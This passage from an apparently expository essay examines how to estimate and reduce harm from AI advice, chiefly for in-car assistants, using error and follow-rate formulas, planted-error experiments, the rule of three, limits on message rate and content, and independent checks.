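### Why the terms can't come from separate studies

It is tempting to take e from a benchmark, f from a laboratory experiment and h from accident records, and multiply them. This gives the right answer only if the terms don't vary together. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through this problem for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Some cancers are harder to find than others, both for the software and for the person reading the scan. A calculation from average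 failure rates therefore needs a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same cases. For wrong advice, the equation is

average of (e × f) = average e × average f + covariance of e and f.

Suppose that half of drivers' questions are about familiar topics, where the assistant is wrong 0.2% of the time and drivers follow 30% of its errors. The other half are about unfamiliar topics, where it is wrong 1.8% of the time and drivers follow 90% of its errors. The average error rate is still 1%, and the average rate of following errors is still 60%. But drivers now follow wrong advice in 84 of every 10,000 uses instead of 60. With the same h and d as before, the total is 10.4 harms per 10,000 uses, slightly more than the automatic system causes.

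An experimenter who planted equal numbers of errors in the two kinds of question would measure a follow rate of 60%. In ordinary use, nine errors in ten would concern unfamiliar matters, and the follow rate would be 84%. The experiment would therefore underestimate how often drivers follow the errors they actually meet.

People seem to follow a lot of wrong advice where the AI is weakest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and 76 of its answers were wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. This may be because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, and because errors can sound plausible. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers over three rounds of increasingly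 dense tasks. The evaluators came to rely more on surface features, such as fluency, and accepted well-written wrong answers.

The type of error may also explain much of the difference in follow rates between experiments. Festor and colleagues' doctors rejected most unsafe doses, but these were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and the doctors were under no time pressure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used subtler errors in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In their study, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw the answer from software that was right 92.3% of the time. Even though they had already given their own answer, they usually failed to overturn the software's errors, which involved pairs of faces close to its borderline between "same" and "different". They also had less expertise than the doctors and could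 no longer see the photographs when they made their final decision, so the plausibility of the errors was not the only difference.

Sometimes people are less likely to follow advice that is more likely to cause harm. A tenfold overdose is very dangerous but easy to notice, whereas a slightly wrong dose is less likely to kill but more likely to be given. In such cases, multiplying the average follow rate by the average chance of harm would overstate the danger.

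The attention effect can also raise f, because a busy person has less capacity for checking. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that overload and time pressure cut short people's own search for problems. A system can cause this overload by raising too many false alarms, so it can make people miss things even if they distrust it. Hua and colleagues found that people relied more on the software when they had seen the faces for less time, but the increase in accepted errors was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A confusing junction could at the same time make a driving assistant more likely to be wrong, the driver less able to check it, and any distraction more dangerous.

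### What testing the advice alone leaves out

A developer can estimate part of the formula without involving operators. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for industrial plants, where a language model might advise staff during a fault. The software takes each answer as a structured record of the proposed action, the supporting evidence and the required authority, and runs checks on it that were written for that plant.

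A record must pass all of these checks:

- It is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant.
- Its evidence is valid and up to date.
- It shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action.
- The action follows procedure and stays within the system's authority.
- A simulation or set of rules predicts no unacceptable physical consequences.

An answer that fails any check gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't compensate for a dangerous action. The software then ranks the remaining answers by usefulness.

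This procedure can catch errors that a test of diagnosis would miss. For example, a model might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommend an action based on a flow measurement that staff have reason to distrust. A model that can't identify the fault may still pass if it tells staff to wait, verify a reading or call someone with more authority. Misra and colleagues also define an advisory level, at which the model may explain, set priorities and suggest checks, but fails if it issues a direct command to operate the plant.

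ADMITBench tests whether advice is wrong and, through the predicted consequences, gives some indication of how much harm it could do. It does not measure f, d or b in the formula. Misra and colleagues say that automation bias and alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many alarms, require studies with operators. A model could pass every check and still send so many correct messages that staff stop reading them. The share of answers that fail is also not the same as e, because engineers choose the test cases, while e depends on how often each situation arises in the plant. The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model.

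Testing the advice alone can nevertheless give an upper limit on the content effect. If a developer assumes that operators follow every error (f = 1), the harm from wrong advice cannot exceed the average of e × h. In the original example, that limit is 10 harms per 10,000 uses, or 12 with distraction. This puts the EDPS's "presumption of automation" into numbers. The limit is pessimistic, but nobody needs to revise it when operators become more trusting. It is valid only if the test cases resemble real use and operators understand the advice correctly, since a driver who mishears "don't turn left" can come to harm from advice that was right.

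### A sequence of tests with people

Estimating the rest of the formula requires tests with people. Starting with cheap, safe tests makes sense, so that a bad system fails before it is used on a road or in a hospital.

**Workload against a reference task.** Drivers in a simulator should drive in silence, during a hands-free call, and while using the assistant. The silent drive shows how much talking distracts them, and the call shows whether the assistant distracts them more than something they already do. Before the test, the developer should set the largest acceptable difference from the call. The assistant should pass only if the whole confidence interval is below that limit. Otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to run a small, noisy study. For example, Gemini Live would fail a limit of five percentage points on Monk and colleagues' data for single questions, because those data are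 consistent with drivers missing signals about seven percentage points more often than during a call.

Researchers should also keep measuring for at least half a minute after each conversation, since the Utah drivers remained slow for up to 27 seconds. The result will indicate only whether d is likely to be larger or smaller than for a phone call, not its value.

The next test should plant errors in the system's advice and measure f while people do the whole task, so that workload can affect how well they check. The planted errors should be ones the system has made, in the proportions it makes them, which avoids the problem with familiar and unfamiliar questions. A control group should do the same task without advice.

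Researchers should report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends, because an overall figure can hide whether people are catching errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), giving people explanations and a more detailed breakdown of an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which they relied on it appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because people agreed with the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time. They did not become better at recognising its errors.

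It is hard to decide how many errors to plant, because people are worse at finding rare things. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items were targets, and missed fewer as targets became more common. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of 40 ratings were wrong, may therefore understate how often radiologists would follow a wrong rating from a system that is rarely wrong.

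Noticing one error can also make people more alert to the next. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether people noticed hidden defects in an AI agent's work. People resolved 12 of 24 defects immediately after the agent visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but they suggest that planting errors close together would make people look more careful than they normally are.

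The cleanest solution is to plant a single error per participant, after a long run of good advice. This requires many participants. With 400, if 60% followed the bad advice, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

**Outcomes against a no-advice baseline.** A trial that randomly gives some people the system and others nothing measures the whole formula at once, including b, without having to multiply its terms. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a small-scale version in which people answered questions with or without access to AI advice. Accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower among those with access, but they were much more confident. Raising the stakes did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. The study was about wrong advice, so it doesn't show what a mostly accurate system would do. But the mismatch between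 confidence and accuracy shows that a trial should measure results rather than ask people how well they did.

Trials of this kind have to be very large when harm is rare. Suppose that 20 in 10,000 uses would end in harm without the system and 28 with it. Researchers would need about 59,000 independent uses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

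The error rate also depends on the mix of cases. In an invented example by Strigini and colleagues, people using the software miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, but 18.9% in a clinic where a tenth are. Researchers can correct for this if they report results for each type of case. If people pay less attention in the clinic because cancers are rarer there, that is harder to correct for.

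Measurement has to continue after release to catch effects that appear as people adapt to the system. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a British guide from Government Communications for organisations introducing AI, recommends regularly comparing decisions made with and without AI, and planning for times when the tool is unavailable. The comparison is most informative if the decisions people make alone are chosen at random. If people choose for themselves, they may keep the AI for difficult cases, which would make it look worse than it is.

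For a driving assistant, the company could switch off the chat function in randomly chosen weeks and compare hard braking and near-crashes with and without it. To detect a loss of skill, it would also need a comparison group of drivers who had never had the assistant, which Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study lacked. An increase in f is harder to detect from ordinary records, because they rarely show which advice was wrong. Where planting errors is safe, organisations can repeat the planted-error test every few months, as airports do with fictional weapons.

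### How many uses without harm are enough

A company may point out that its assistant has answered thousands of questions without hurting anyone. The rule of three shows how much this proves. If the chance of harm in each use is p, and uses are independent, the chance of getting through n uses without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

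If we take logarithms and approximate ln(1 − p) as −p, which is close when p is small, we get np ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n. To show that harm occurs in no more than 1 in 100,000 uses, a company needs 300,000 uses without harm.

Short trials therefore provide little evidence of safety. An assistant that caused 8 harms per 10,000 uses, as in the original example, would have about a 9% chance of completing 3,000 uses without causing any. If one harm occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company would need roughly 475,000 uses to support the same limit of 1 in 100,000.

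Uses are rarely independent. If 1,000 drivers ask 300 questions each, the 300,000 questions come from only 1,000 people, who may all live where the roads are easy to drive. They also all use the same software, so a fault that appears only in snow won't show up in a summer trial, however many questions they ask. An update to the language model may change its errors, so the company can't assume that uses of the old version count as evidence about the new one. It also can't count harms that nobody reports. If it learns of only half the harms, it needs twice as many uses to establish the same upper limit.

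The rule is most useful for harms that would almost never happen without the system, such as poisoning by a substance a chatbot recommended. It doesn't work well for crashes, because some drivers will crash during a conversation even if the conversation has no effect, so with enough uses the count will not be zero. Only a comparison with similar driving without the assistant can show how many crashes it added.

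### Limits on timing, rate and content

The most direct way to lower d is to keep the assistant quiet when driving is difficult. It can only go quiet in time if it has information about the traffic ahead, which chatbots in CarPlay don't have. But a driver who asks which lane to take needs the answer before the junction, so a sensible design would interrupt a chat about mortgages and still give a short answer about the lane. Developers would have to test whether drivers accept the silence, because a driver who keeps repeating the question may be more distracted than one who gets an answer.

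Another option is to limit how often the system sends messages and what they can contain. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype that uses Llama 3, an open language model, to coach a learner driver. The model can send only three signals: do nothing, warn the driver, or make the car act, for example by braking. Each signal comes with a single sentence, and the program passes on no more than one corrective instruction per second. If the model takes too long, a fixed program takes over and can brake or pull over. The coach is not advisory-only, because it can control the car, but an advisory system could use the same limits on its messages.

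The limit of one instruction per second is too loose for a system that speaks, because most sentences take longer than a second to say. If drivers needed the full 27 seconds to recover from each message, the limit would be about two per minute. Drivers probably recover faster from a brief warning than from the voice tasks in Utah, so the right limit is somewhere in between, and experiments could find it.

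The coach's three signals restrict what it can do more than what it can say, because the model writes the sentence itself. A stricter design would choose from a list of approved sentences, much like the low-bandwidth oracle. Developers could then test every sentence in advance, keeping those that are rarely disastrous, such as "slow down", and leaving out those that would be dangerous at the wrong moment, such as "change lane now". Such a list lowers e and h, but it also lowers b, because the system can't help with anything the list doesn't cover.

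A model can still choose wrongly from a short list. The smallest version of Llama 3 failed to stop the simulated car at a stop sign, although the instructions included simple numerical rules for when to warn and when to act. Ordinary software could apply those rules without error. It would be safer to let such software choose the signal and use the language model, if at all, only to phrase it.

The coach also shows how hard it is to guarantee timing. Prahlad and colleagues ran each model 300 times and used the slowest response as its deadline, which was 250 milliseconds for the middle-sized model. The models later missed some deadlines, which Prahlad and colleagues attributed mainly to the load from the rest of the program, the frequency of requests and the changing driving situation. The rule of three suggests that some misses were likely even without these problems. After 300 runs, one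 can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of later runs will be slower than the slowest so far. The coach calls the model ten times a second, so a rate of 1% would mean a late response every ten seconds. The only driver in these tests was simulated and behaved in a fixed way, so the tests provide no evidence about f or d.

Limiting the amount of advice also makes sense in offices and hospitals. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for capping AI output at what people can properly check. Better accuracy wouldn't remove the need for a cap, because people still have to deal with each output they accept, and rare errors are harder to find. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the experiments on rare targets. A cap is a poor solution where delay is harmful, as when patients are waiting for scan results.

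### Checking before acting

An independent check can lower the follow rate. In the original example, a check that caught 90% of the errors drivers were about to follow would reduce the harm from wrong advice from 6 per 10,000 uses to 0.6. This assumes the check is as good at catching the errors people miss as it is at catching other errors. If the check relies on the same evidence as the original advice, as when a witness confirms a face-recognition match by judging resemblance, it will catch far fewer.

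Asking a colleague may help. In the study by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, and the share rose to 92% when the count included doses they referred to a senior doctor. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and a referral reduces harm only if the senior doctor rejects the dose. Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not more at the patient's chart or monitor. A better check might therefore require doctors to confirm a particular fact, such as the patient's blood pressure, before accepting a change in dose.

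Developers can also avoid showing people the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a method in which people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. These people showed fewer signs of relying too much on the model. But on questions the model had got right, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than people who had seen its leading answers. The method seems to lower both f and b.

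Feedback is more promising because it can make people follow a bad adviser less and a good one more, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments when people learned the correct answer after each conversation. Drivers seldom get such feedback because most wrong advice has no visible consequence. A navigation app could provide some by telling them after a trip which of its instructions were wrong.
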